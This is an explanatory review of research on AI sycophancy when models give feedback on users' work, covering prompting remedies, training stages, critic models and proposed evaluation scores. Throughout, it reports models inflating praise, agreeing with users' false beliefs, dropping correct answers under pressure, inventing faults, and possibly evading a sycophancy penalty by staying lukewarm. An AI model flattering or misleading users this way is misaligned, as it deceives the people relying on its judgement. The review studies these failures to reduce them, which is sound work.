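The instructions had little effect once the user gave an argument. If feedback works the same way, a student who explains why her essay succeeds may lose the benefit of the instructions, so she would do better to submit the essay without defending it.

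The reflective version was the most effective instruction, but it also reduced accuracy the most. Llama's accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, fell from 57.0% to 35.9% with the reflective version, but only to 54.6% with the assertive version.

Another side effect is stubbornness. Instructions that made a model less likely to follow the user usually also made it less likely to follow a reliable source. Models differ in the same way without any instruction. Claude Opus 5 adopted the user's suggestion 21% of the time and a reliable source's suggestion 27% of the time, compared with 78% and 98% for Claude Sonnet 5. A stubborn assistant might resist a student's flattering view of her essay but also ignore her when she points out that it has misread a paragraph.

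### Turning a statement into a question

Telling an assistant "This essay is ready to submit", rather than asking whether it is, gives the assistant a claim to agree with. Dubois, Ududec and colleagues (2026) tested this difference in *Ask Don't Tell*, using 40 debatable questions about hobbies, relationships, mental health and medicine. They wrote each question in 11 forms, including "I believe that..." and "I am convinced that...", and gave them to GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Two models scored each answer for sycophancy from 0 to 15.

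Questions received sycophancy scores close to zero, and claims scored higher the more certain the user sounded. The researchers then tried three remedies on the claims and reported the effects in log-odds. In one, a separate model first turned the claim into a question, which lowered the estimate from 1.13 with no remedy to −0.55. The odds of a higher sycophancy score therefore fell by a factor of about 5.4 (e^1.68).

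| Remedy | Odds of a higher sycophancy score divided by |
|---|---|
| A separate model turns the claim into a question, and the assistant answers only that | 5.4 |
| The assistant turns the claim into a question, then answers | 2.6 |
| The assistant answers "without being sycophantic" | 1.9 |

These ratios make the problem look larger than it was, because half of all the answers scored 1 or less. Part of the improvement may also come from the measure, because two of its five parts were excessive agreement and avoiding disagreement, and a plain question contains no claim to agree or disagree with. Dubois and colleagues warn that automatic rewriting could change the meaning of a user's message, and that answers might seem less empathetic. They didn't test whether the answers stayed accurate.

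Including the user's opinion in a prompt can bias a model toward agreement even if the prompt ends with a question. Parikh (2026), in *This Is a Good Paper, Right?*, asked 106 models about personal decisions such as naming a cat or taking a job. Changing "Is Luna the better choice?" to "I've settled on Luna. Is it the better choice?" raised agreement by 24 points on average, and agreement rose in 105 of the models.

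Sounding unsure doesn't help either. "Luna is the better choice, maybe?" drew more agreement than "Luna is the better choice, right?" in 103 of the 106 models. This seems to conflict with the finding that certainty increases sycophancy, but "maybe" also weakens the claim, which makes it easier to accept. Many newer models agreed less when the user added "right?" than when they asked a neutral question. Parikh doubts that this makes them better advisers, because the same models gave in when the user stated the same preference without "right?".

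When users ask for feedback on their work, even a neutral question such as "What do you think?" may increase excessive praise. A narrower question, such as "Does the essay state its thesis on the first page?", leaves less room for a compliment.

### Leaving out the author

If a student doesn't say that an essay is hers, the assistant can't inflate its praise in response to "I wrote this", but it can still be too lenient in general. In *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (2026), two models reviewed anonymised papers. Human reviewers had given average scores of 3.4 to clear rejections, 5.4 to borderline papers and 6.8 to clear acceptances. Both models gave every group an average between 7.0 and 7.2 when they saw only the text, and scored the papers even higher when they also saw the figures.

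Describing the user in the third person is a weaker remedy. Dubois and colleagues had models change "I believe" to "the user believes" before answering, which divided the odds of a higher sycophancy score by only about 1.3. Telling the model not to be sycophantic divided the odds by 2.0 in the same test. The small effect of the rewording isn't surprising, because the prompt still contained the user's opinion.

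Crediting the opinion to somebody else can backfire. Shapira and colleagues found that four leading models followed an unsupported claim more often when it came from the user than from a neutral third party, and far more often still when it came from an apparently credible source. "My professor loved this" could therefore inflate feedback more than "I love this" does. In the same study, telling the models that only an independent grader would see their answers made little difference to how often they followed the user's false belief, so the opinion in the prompt may matter more than who will read the reply.

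Seo, Atanasova and Augenstein (2026), in *Claim Framing as a Driver of LLM Sycophancy*, tested 14 models on about 42,000 factual questions and found that wrong answers framed with "we" reduced accuracy the most. Accuracy fell by 29 percentage points when the user wrote "We think the answer is..." and gave a wrong answer, and by 16 points when the prompt credited the wrong answer to an expert. A claim credited to ChatGPT had less influence than one from other outside sources. These questions had one right answer, unlike requests for feedback on a draft, but a student might still avoid calling a draft "ours" when asking for feedback.

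### Faults first, with a rubric

A rubric replaces "Is this good?" with narrower questions. If the assistant must also quote a sentence to support each score, the user can check whether the quotation shows what the assistant claims. Asking for faults before a mark may help because a language model bases each word on the text before it, so the list of faults can influence the mark instead of the mark influencing the list.

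The evidence-first prompt for code smells, which put a checklist before the rating, made the answers more consistent. But most of one model's warnings about Data Classes were false alarms, so a checklist can also lead an assistant to report faults that aren't there.

Giving a model criteria doesn't guarantee that it will distinguish strong work from weak. The models that praised every trainee teacher's project had a marking rubric, and GPT-4o had the conferences' guidelines when it gave its flat scores.

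The wording of the criteria can also change the ratings. *PRAIB* (2026), a benchmark of AI reviewing, compared two sets of instructions on the same papers. Models made between 1.2 and 5.5 times as many cross-references with the longer set. Only GPT-5 gave similar ratings under both sets, with an agreement of 0.76 on one conference's papers and 0.47 on another's, where 1 is perfect. Agreement for the other models was near zero or below. This measure also falls when one set of instructions lowers ratings overall, so those models may have ranked the papers more consistently than the figures suggest.

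A rubric can also create false confidence. Human markers are prone to a *halo effect*, in which a good overall impression raises the score on every criterion. If an assistant does the same, five scores of 8 may all reflect a single favourable impression.

### Comparing two pieces

Asking an assistant which of two drafts is stronger cancels out inflation that applies equally to both, such as 2 points added to every score. Comparison can't help, though, if the assistant barely distinguishes good work from bad.

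It doesn't remove bias about authors either, as Haverals and Martin showed by swapping labels, so a student comparing her essay with a classmate's should leave both names out. Earlier studies cited by Li, Wang and colleagues found that AI judges can also favour an answer because of its position or length. She can check for position bias by asking again in a new conversation with the order reversed, and she should distrust the result if the winner changes.

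Comparing two drafts doesn't show how good either one is, since both may be weak. Comparing the student's draft with an essay that a teacher has already marked would be more useful. If the assistant consistently prefers a sample that earned a 6, the student has some reason to think that hers deserves a lower mark.

### Supplying a score anchor

An *anchor* is a score or marked example that shows the assistant where on the scale to start. Preiss and Yang (2026), in *Guiding LLM Peer Reviewers*, tested the most favourable case, in which the prompt gave the correct score. They used 98 health research papers that specialists had rated from 1 to 4. In the main analysis, Llama 3.1 8B reviewed each paper under three settings, with and without the specialists' rounded average in the prompt.

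Without the anchor, 82 of the 294 reviews rated the paper too high and 68 rated it too low. Adding the anchor corrected 38 of the 82 high ratings, but 37 were still too high and 7 apparently became too low. It also corrected 31 of the 68 low ratings.

The anchor corrected 69 scores, but overall accuracy rose only from 49.0% to 55.1%, or from 144 correct scores to 162. The anchor must therefore also have made 51 correct scores wrong, even though it was correct each time. Accuracy rose much more for the largest model, Llama 3.1 405B, from 63.9% to 84.4%.

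Reviews whose inflated scores were successfully corrected still covered little of the specialists' criticism, so an author could receive the right score without learning why it was low. On a scale where 1 means full coverage, reviews that had first overrated a paper scored 0.24 after a successful correction and 0.20 where the overrating persisted.

The correct mark is an impractical anchor, because a student who already had it wouldn't need the assistant to supply it. Examples are more practical, but they didn't help in *When Your Reviewer is an LLM*, where most papers still got an 8 after the researchers supplied reference papers as a standard. A wrong anchor may also do harm. When Preiss and Yang supplied every score from 1 to 4 in turn, the final scores tended to follow the supplied ones, though weakly (a correlation of 0.32). A user who writes "I think this is an 8" could influence the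 assistant's score in the same way.

### Who would use these methods

Developers can build some of these remedies into a product. Dubois and colleagues suggest putting the instruction to rewrite claims as questions in the system prompt, so that users don't have to know about it. Otherwise, users have to suspect that the praise is inflated before they would think to use the remedy.

The researchers applied the remedies themselves, so their experiments don't show who would choose to use them. The people who need them most probably wouldn't. Most students in the debugging study, for example, couldn't tell the endorsing chatbot from the correcting one. People who are certain of their claims also tend to get the most sycophantic answers, and they have the least reason to rephrase those claims as questions. A student who believes her 7 will probably hand in the essay without asking for a rubric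 or a comparison.

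## Training models to criticise accurately without harshness

Developers who change how a model learns could improve feedback for everyone who uses it, including people who never suspect that their marks are too high, while a student who asks for a rubric improves only one conversation. But training usually changes several things at once, so a model that learns to praise less may also learn to sound cold or to report faults that aren't there.

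### Two early results that seem to disagree

Sharma and colleagues found that feedback sycophancy rose during Claude 2's reinforcement learning. It was already present when that stage began, so earlier training must have contributed too. A preference model that strongly penalised flattery should have reduced the sycophancy, but the one used in training did not.

They also used *best-of-N sampling*, in which an assistant writes N answers and a preference model picks the one it scores highest. The assistant itself doesn't change, and a larger N gives the preference model more influence. The researchers used up to 32 answers per request. They compared Claude 2's preference model as it was with the same model given an added opening exchange in which the user asked for truthful answers. The version with the added exchange consistently picked less sycophantic answers.

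Papadatos and Freedman (2024), in *Linear Probe Penalties Reduce LLM Sycophancy*, got a different result with poems and an open model, Starling. When they used Starling's own preference model to pick the best of N answers, feedback sycophancy fell as N grew. Yet Starling, which had gone through reinforcement learning against that same preference model, was slightly more sycophantic than the model it started from. With a larger preference model, UltraRM, best-of-N sampling increased feedback sycophancy.

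These results can all be true, because the preference models learned from different data. The Claude 2 and UltraRM models learned partly from human choices, while the Starling model learned only from an AI's choices. Papadatos and Freedman suggest that the Starling model didn't learn the human preference for flattery because its data contained no human choices, or that it was too small to learn that preference. They acknowledge that the first explanation is shaky, since the AI that made those choices was itself prone to sycophancy.

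Best-of-N sampling also differs from reinforcement learning in that it can only choose among answers the assistant already writes. Reinforcement learning changes how the assistant responds to every kind of request, so a habit rewarded in ordinary conversation could spread to comments on poems. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) notes that the earlier evidence mostly can't separate the effect of the reward from the effect of the optimisation method. Starling's increase could also be due to chance, because it was small and the comparison used only 100 poems. All of these models are several generations old.

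Users' dislike of a poem shifted Starling's feedback more than their approval did. The feedback was more positive than the baseline for 70% of poems the user liked and 7% of poems the user disliked, which is 20 points above and 43 points below the neutral point of 50%.

Papadatos and Freedman's remedy was a *probe*, a small classifier that reads the activity inside the preference model and estimates how sycophantic an answer is. They subtracted this estimate from the reward:

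new reward = original reward − λ × sycophancy score

The number λ sets the size of the penalty. Picking answers by the new reward reduced feedback sycophancy with both preference models. But when the user liked a poem, the probe's training examples labelled positive feedback as sycophantic and neutral feedback as not sycophantic, regardless of the poem's quality. An assistant could therefore avoid the penalty by being lukewarm about everything. The experiment measured how closely feedback followed the user's opinion, but didn't check whether the feedback was accurate.

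### Which stage of training is responsible

Most researchers whom Ye and colleagues surveyed blamed preference training for sycophancy. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) tested that belief in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, using three families of small open models whose developers had released a copy after each stage of training, including the training on example answers that comes before preference training.

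The table averages their results over the three families. Higher figures mean more sycophancy, though 50% is neutral for matching opinions.

| Behaviour | Text prediction only | After example answers | After preference training | Final model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abandons a correct answer under pressure | 67.8% | 54.9% | 52.3% | 52.1% |
| Matches the user's stated opinion | 71.7% | 85.4% | 88.5% | 92.9% |
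| Validates, hedges or accepts the user's framing | 47.2% | 78.3% | 78.6% | 78.4% |

Preference training raised sycophancy in only four of the nine combinations of model and test, by 4.2 percentage points on average. The example answers made a much larger difference to the last of the three behaviours, which is the closest to inflated praise. There were also 7 to 43 times as many example answers as preference examples.

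This is good evidence that preference training isn't the only cause, but human preferences could still contribute. Many of the example answers came from other AI models that had themselves been through preference training, so a small model could learn to flatter by imitating them. Yang and colleagues acknowledge this, and also found that the preferred answers in all three preference datasets leaned further towards sycophancy than the rejected ones. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) describes earlier work on 17 models in which alignment training, a broad term for these later stages, increased sycophancy.

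None of the three tests asked for feedback on a user's work, so it is still unknown how much feedback sycophancy each stage causes. Developers have reason to check the example answers too. If those answers call every submitted poem "beautiful", the model will have learned to do the same before any rater expresses a preference.

The result also complicates a remedy proposed in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, which is to constrain preference training so that the model agrees with users no more often than it did before. This would stop preference training from making matters worse, but a model that already flattered people would continue to do so.

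### What raters and rubrics reward

A rater can reasonably prefer a comment that praises a good essay. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) therefore separates cases where agreement was appropriate from cases where it wasn't. The researchers, most of them at Meta, labelled users' claims in three human preference datasets and measured which answers were more validating. One category, claims about the user's own actions and outputs, is close to feedback on work.

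Each figure is the percentage of comparisons in which people preferred the more validating answer, minus the percentage in which they preferred the less validating one.

| Claim about the user's own actions or outputs | Anthropic's HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid | +15.1 | +11.5 | +3.1 |
| Impossible to verify | +8.6 | +7.9 | −1.5 |

People rewarded validation most when the user was right, which is what a developer would want. But if most of the claims in the data are valid, a model can earn nearly as much reward by learning to agree with users about their work as by learning to tell good work from bad. Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest checking how the data divides between cases where the user is right and cases where the user needs correcting, then giving more weight to the second group.

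Raters' instructions, as well as their tastes, may explain the differences between the collections. Paid workers for HH-RLHF were asked to choose as if they had written the request, while visitors to Chatbot Arena voted on answers to their own questions. Community Alignment's raters were recruited in five countries for a study of differences in values. Asking raters "Which comment would help this writer most?" might lead to different choices than asking "Which do you prefer?"

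The written criteria matter even more when an AI supplies the preferences. Bhattacharjee and colleagues had Claude Opus write grading rubrics for 20 desirable values, such as empathy and supportiveness, without mentioning sycophancy. The supportiveness rubric rewarded answers that "validate their views" and penalised those that "challenge the user's position". The social harmony rubric favoured avoiding contentious corrections even when the user was factually wrong.

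They then used these rubrics to train copies of a small model, Llama 3.2 3B. For each value, they trained one copy with a rubric that favoured it and another with a rubric that favoured its opposite. After 1,000 steps, the first group agreed inappropriately in 39.9% of test cases and the second in 36.9%. A model trained with a neutral judge did so in 37.9%. Supportiveness produced the largest gap, at 6 points.

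The effect is modest, and the researchers had deliberately chosen values likely to produce it. With 20 values chosen at random, the gaps went in both directions. The measure also counts only inappropriate agreement, so it misses cases where a model strongly disputes a valid claim. The copies that looked less sycophantic might have been attacking more good work.

Still, a rubric with similar wording could reward inflated praise. A developer who wants supportive feedback on essays could easily reward "affirms the writer's strengths" and forget to check whether the essay has those strengths.

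### Does warmth cost accuracy?

If being kind necessarily made a model less accurate, developers would have to choose between flattery and coldness. The strongest evidence that kindness and accuracy conflict comes from Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*. They had GPT-4o rewrite the answers in 1,617 real ChatGPT conversations more warmly while keeping the content. They then trained five models, including GPT-4o, on the rewritten answers.

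The warm models gave wrong answers 7.4 percentage points more often than the originals on questions about general knowledge, common misconceptions, conspiracy theories and medicine. The gap was 11 points when the user stated a false belief, and about 12 when the user also expressed an emotion. The paper's abstract gives a range of 10 to 30 points, which seems to describe particular models and conditions, not the average.

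Training on almost anything can damage a model, so the researchers also trained three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold style (direct, concise and unemotional). These models did about as well as the originals or better, with error rates between 3 points higher and 13 points lower. The warm models gave shorter answers, but adjusting for length reduced the average effect of warmth training only from 7.4 points to 7.0.

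Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026), in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*, object that this leaves out an important comparison. They collected 15,870 conversations from the same source, then trained copies of three models on ChatGPT's original answers and other copies on warm versions of those answers. The table shows the percentage of correct answers on three tests that both teams used.

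| Test and model | Before training | After original answers | After warm answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA, Llama | 74 | 65 | 65 |
| TruthfulQA, Qwen3 | 82 | 73 | 76 |
| TruthfulQA, DeepSeek-R1 | 73 | 70 | 71 |
| TriviaQA, Llama | 66 | 64 | 60 |
| TriviaQA, Qwen3 | 54 | 49 | 45 |
| TriviaQA, DeepSeek-R1 | 49 | 35 | 44 |
| MedQA, Llama | 59 | 57 | 56 |
| MedQA, Qwen3 | 66 | 63 | 62 |
| MedQA, DeepSeek-R1 | 68 | 58 | 59 |

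Accuracy fell by an average of 6.3 points after training on the original answers and 5.9 points after training on the warm ones. The loss in these models therefore came from learning to imitate the conversations, and warmth made almost no difference.

The experiments differ enough that both results could be correct. Shi and colleagues used about ten times as many conversations, so their models had more opportunity to lose earlier skills. GPT-4o had rewritten the cold answers in the first experiment, so imitating them may have been less harmful than imitating ChatGPT's originals. Ibrahim and colleagues acknowledge that their warm and cold answers may have differed in more than warmth. A clearer test would have one model rewrite the same answers in warm, cold and neutral styles, then train on each version with identical settings.

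The reply is less convincing about sycophancy. The three models in Shi and colleagues' study already sided with the user's opinion in about 94% to 96% of test questions before any extra training. Warmth could raise that rate only slightly, so the study doesn't rule out that warmth makes models more sycophantic.

The two sides may also mean different things by warmth. Ibrahim and colleagues' warm style included "validating language" as well as empathy and informality. A model that learns to validate people is learning what to conclude as well as what tone to use, so it isn't surprising if it then tells more of them that they are right. The experiment is good evidence that the usual way of training a model to be warm makes it less accurate, but weaker evidence that a model can't deliver an accurate criticism gently. Ibrahim and colleagues don't claim that every method would have the same effect,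 and they suggest training on examples of warm but honest disagreement, such as the responses of skilled therapists.

Shi and colleagues similarly matched tone to the task in 4,803 examples, with direct answers for maths, professional ones for medicine, warm ones for emotional support and firm ones for questions that invite sycophancy. With this approach, Llama went against the user's opinion in 9.6% of cases instead of 3.7%, but did worse at writing code. Honesty under pressure improved considerably in Qwen3 and declined somewhat in the other two models. All three still agreed with the user more than 90% of the time.

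Neither team asked the models to judge a user's work. Cheng, Lee and colleagues found that making the tone friendlier without changing the verdict had no significant effect on people's judgements, so a kind tone needn't weaken an accurate verdict.

*FIGS* (2026) offers a cleaner way to separate warmth from sycophancy. It pairs replies that share a warm opening sentence and the same reasoning but reach different conclusions. One conclusion follows from the evidence, and the other just goes along with the user. A measure of sycophancy that flags both replies is detecting warmth.

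*FIGS* uses these pairs for testing, but the same design could supply training examples. Both comments on a weak essay could begin "You've clearly got a lot to say about homework" and explain that the thesis comes last and two arguments repeat each other. One would then recommend a rewrite, while the other would call the essay ready to hand in. Since the tone is the same, a model can earn the reward only by learning which conclusion is right.

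### Rewarding the faults a model finds

Another approach is to train models to criticise. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022), Saunders, Yeh and colleagues at OpenAI trained language models to write critiques of summaries. People given the critiques found about 50% more flaws than people working alone. The models could also sometimes classify an answer as bad without being able to explain why. An assistant with that limitation might give a weak essay the right mark without telling the student what to fix.

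OpenAI later trained a model, CriticGPT, to find bugs in code (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024, *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*). People inserted bugs into programs ChatGPT had written and described each bug, so the trainers knew of at least one real fault in each program. CriticGPT caught more of the inserted bugs than paid human reviewers did, but it also reported bugs that didn't exist.

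The researchers could adjust how many problems the critic reported, and the settings that caught more real bugs also produced more false alarms. Suppose a program has 10 bugs, and the critic reports 5 of them with 1 false alarm on a cautious setting, or 8 of them with 12 false alarms on a thorough one. An experienced programmer who can dismiss a false alarm in a minute might prefer the thorough setting, but a beginner who doesn't recognise the false alarms might rewrite 12 pieces of working code.

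Human reviewers working with CriticGPT reported fewer false bugs than CriticGPT did alone, because they could discard some of them. A student working alone with an assistant has no such reviewer, so an assistant for beginners should probably be more cautious about what it reports as a bug.

Training can reward a critique for its usefulness instead of its appearance. In *Teaching Language Models to Critique via Reinforcement Learning* (2025), Xie and colleagues trained a critic model whose comments a second model used to revise a program. The critic was rewarded when the revised program was correct, so neither compliments nor invented faults were rewarded unless they helped the second model.

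This works because a computer can run the program. An essay can't be tested this way, and if another AI graded the revision, its own leniency would affect the reward. In all three projects, the models also criticised work with no author waiting for feedback. The projects show that training can make a model better at finding faults, but a tutor also needs to decide which faults a discouraged beginner should hear about first.

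### Why banning compliments isn't enough

Some developers have tried to remove flattery by targeting its most obvious sign. In its 2025 technical report on Kimi K2, the Chinese company Moonshot AI describes a stage of reinforcement learning in which the model compared its own answers using written rules. One rule forbids opening an answer with compliments to the user or the question, such as "Good question!", and another forbids explaining why the answer is good.

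A program can easily enforce a rule like this by checking the first sentence of every answer. The rule probably makes assistants less tiresome. But we can consider three comments on the student's essay, which is worth 5.

| Comment | Opens with a compliment | Mark |
|---|---|---|
| "What a thoughtful essay! I'd give it 7." | Yes | 7 |
| "The argument is clear and well organised. 7 out of 10." | No | 7 |
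| "Great choice of topic. The thesis comes too late, though, so 5 out of 10." | Yes | 5 |

The rule allows the second comment but rejects the first and the third, which is the only accurate one. The second may be the most misleading of the three, because it reads like an impartial assessment. Training a model with the rule could teach it to move its approval from the greeting to the body of the review.

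Vennemeyer and colleagues found that most praise from the models they tested was about the user's work, which a ban on complimenting the user or the question might not affect. The Moonshot report warns that its rules may favour answers that sound confident even when the matter is uncertain or subjective. A model trained on those rules could therefore still flatter users about their poems and business plans, but in a confident tone that makes the flattery less obvious.

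### Written rules and complaints about coldness

Developers also use written guidelines for model behaviour in training. The February 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec says that when critiquing users' ideas or work, the assistant should be constructive and act as a "firm sounding board" rather than simply handing out praise.

Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, addresses the same problem through a more general standard of honesty. Under it, Claude should be "diplomatically honest, but not dishonestly diplomatic". Claude may choose what to emphasise and frame bad news with compassion, but it must not mislead people. It should also engage critically with speculative ideas instead of offering empty validation.

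Both documents allow kindness but require an honest verdict. Neither is precise enough to train on alone. Two raters could disagree about whether a "constructive" comment on a weak essay should mention all eight of its faults or only the worst two. Letting the reviewer choose what to emphasise is also risky, because a review that describes five small strengths at length and mentions the fatal weakness only in its last line can mislead without containing a false sentence. OpenAI already had a rule against sycophancy when it released the flattering GPT-4o update, so having the rule did not guarantee the behaviour.

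Developers also have a commercial reason to hesitate. In August 2025, OpenAI replaced GPT-4o in ChatGPT with GPT-5 and reported that, on its own tests, sycophantic replies had fallen from 14.5% to below 6%. Many users complained that the new model was cold, and some said they missed the old one like a friend. OpenAI brought GPT-4o back for paying customers within days. About a week after the launch, it announced it was making GPT-5 warmer, with small touches such as "Good question" and "Great start", and said its internal tests showed no increase in sycophancy.

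The complaints don't prove that people want inflated praise. GPT-5 also wrote shorter answers and differed in many other ways, and the people who complained were not a random sample of users. Someone who misses a friendly manner may still want honest feedback.

Of OpenAI's two examples of warmth, "Good question" is hardly a comment on the user's work, but "Great start", in reply to a draft, is a judgement that will be false for many drafts. An assistant could be just as friendly without judging the draft by saying "I'm glad you sent this before the deadline". A developer who wants to restore warmth without bringing back flattery would do better to add sentences like that.

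### High standards and assurance

Teachers face this problem too, and one solution has experimental support. In *The Mentor's Dilemma* (Cohen, Steele and Ross, 1999), Black and white university students wrote a letter praising a favourite teacher, then received critical feedback on it. Some received only the criticism, some also received general praise, and others were also told that the reviewer was applying a high standard and believed they could meet it.

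Black students who received criticism alone were more likely than white students to suspect the reviewer of bias, and were less motivated to revise. General praise helped somewhat. The combination of high standards and assurance worked better, and both groups responded well to it. The researchers argue that a student who has reason to expect prejudice can't tell whether harsh comments reflect her work or the reviewer's opinion of people like her, and that the added message removes that doubt.

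Yeager and colleagues (2014), in *Breaking the Cycle of Mistrust*, tested a shorter version in American schools. Teachers wrote critical comments on pupils' essays as usual, and the researchers attached a note to each essay. Some notes said the teacher had commented because they had high expectations that the pupil could meet. The others said only that the comments were feedback. About 70% of Black pupils who got the first note chose to revise, compared with under a fifth of those who got the second. The difference among white pupils was smaller.

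This design keeps the criticism the same and changes only the words around it, which most of the AI trials on learning did not do. The results suggest that adding a sentence or two can change how people use criticism without softening the criticism itself. But the first school experiment had only 44 pupils, so the size of the effect is uncertain. The benefit was also largest among pupils who had reason to distrust their teacher, so students who trust their AI assistant may not need the reassurance.

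Telling a student "I know you can reach this standard" may not work the same way when it comes from an AI. A teacher who says it has watched the pupil for months and will mark the next essay too. An assistant that has read one page by a stranger has no grounds for saying it, and if it says the same to everyone, the sentence is just another compliment. It would also be a form of person praise, since it makes a claim about the student's ability.

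An assistant could reassure a student more honestly by pointing to evidence. For example, she can check a
claim like "Your second paragraph already does what the others need to do." If she has shared earlier drafts, the assistant could mention a fault she has since learned to fix. If it knows nothing about her, it can still explain the standard and describe a manageable next step.

A trial with AI feedback could closely copy the school experiment. Every student would get the same mark and list of faults. One group would also get the standard message about high expectations, another an assurance based on their own text, and a third a neutral sentence of similar length. Researchers would count how many students in each group revise, and teachers would mark the new drafts without knowing which message each student got. It would also help to ask students what mark they expect, since an assurance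 that makes them overrate the current draft would have the same effect as inflated praise.

### A training target with four scores

These experiments suggest that a developer should measure at least four things, and keep the scores apart.

*Verdict error* is the average of |*m* − *g*| across a set of essays, where *m* is the assistant's mark for an essay and *g* is the average mark from several independent expert graders. The set should include weak, average and strong work, so that giving every essay a similar mark produces errors. Where graders disagree, the developer can't expect the error to fall to zero.

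The *cue effect* measures feedback sycophancy in marks. It is |*c* − *m*|, where *c* is an essay's mark with a cue such as "I wrote this" or "I really dislike this" and *m* is its mark without one, averaged over many essays, each marked several times with and without the cue. The cues should also include what the assistant remembers about the user. When Bhattacharjee and colleagues put a short profile of the user directly before a message designed to invite agreement, inappropriate agreement rose in all 14 models they tested, by 7 percentage points on average. The rise ranged from 0.3 points in Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 in GPT-4o mini.

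*Invented faults* are criticisms that experts reject after checking the work. An assistant can avoid inventing faults by criticising nothing, so the developer also has to count the serious faults it misses. Missed faults are easier to count when they have been planted in the work, like the bugs inserted into code for CriticGPT.

*Perceived respect* is how far users feel that a comment took them and their work seriously. Users may rate a comment as more respectful just because it gave them a higher mark, so ratings should be compared only between comments that give the same mark and point out the same faults. The question should ask about respect, since "Did you like this feedback?" would probably reward flattery.

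Combining the four scores into one reward would let an assistant make up for a wrong verdict by being charming, although it would be simpler. In this invented example, the total is the respect score minus the other three.

| Assistant | Verdict error | Cue effect | Invented faults per essay | Respect (1 to 7) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flattering | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 6.6 | 4.5 |
| Accurate but curt | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 4.0 | 3.2 |
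| Kind but overcritical | 0.6 | 0.1 | 2.0 | 5.5 | 2.8 |
| Accurate and respectful | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 5.2 | 4.4 |

The flattering assistant ranks first, even though its marks are three times as far from the experts' marks as those of the best alternative. Weighting the scores differently would change which assistant ranks first here, but training would still push a model towards whichever score was easiest to raise.

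A safer method is to set limits on the first three scores and use respect only to choose among the assistants that meet them. If the limits are a verdict error of 1, a cue effect of 0.3 and one invented fault per two essays, only the two accurate assistants qualify, and the more respectful one is chosen. A developer could do the same in training by discarding comments with wrong verdicts or false criticisms before asking anyone which of the rest is kindest.

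Setting the limits takes judgement. Developers might allow a tutor for nine-year-olds fewer invented faults and accept that it will miss more real ones, but they should probably do the reverse for a reviewer of aircraft software. Expert marks are expensive, so a developer would be tempted to have a model supply them, and that model may have the same leniency the training is meant to remove. The final test, at least, should use new work marked by people who played no part in the training.
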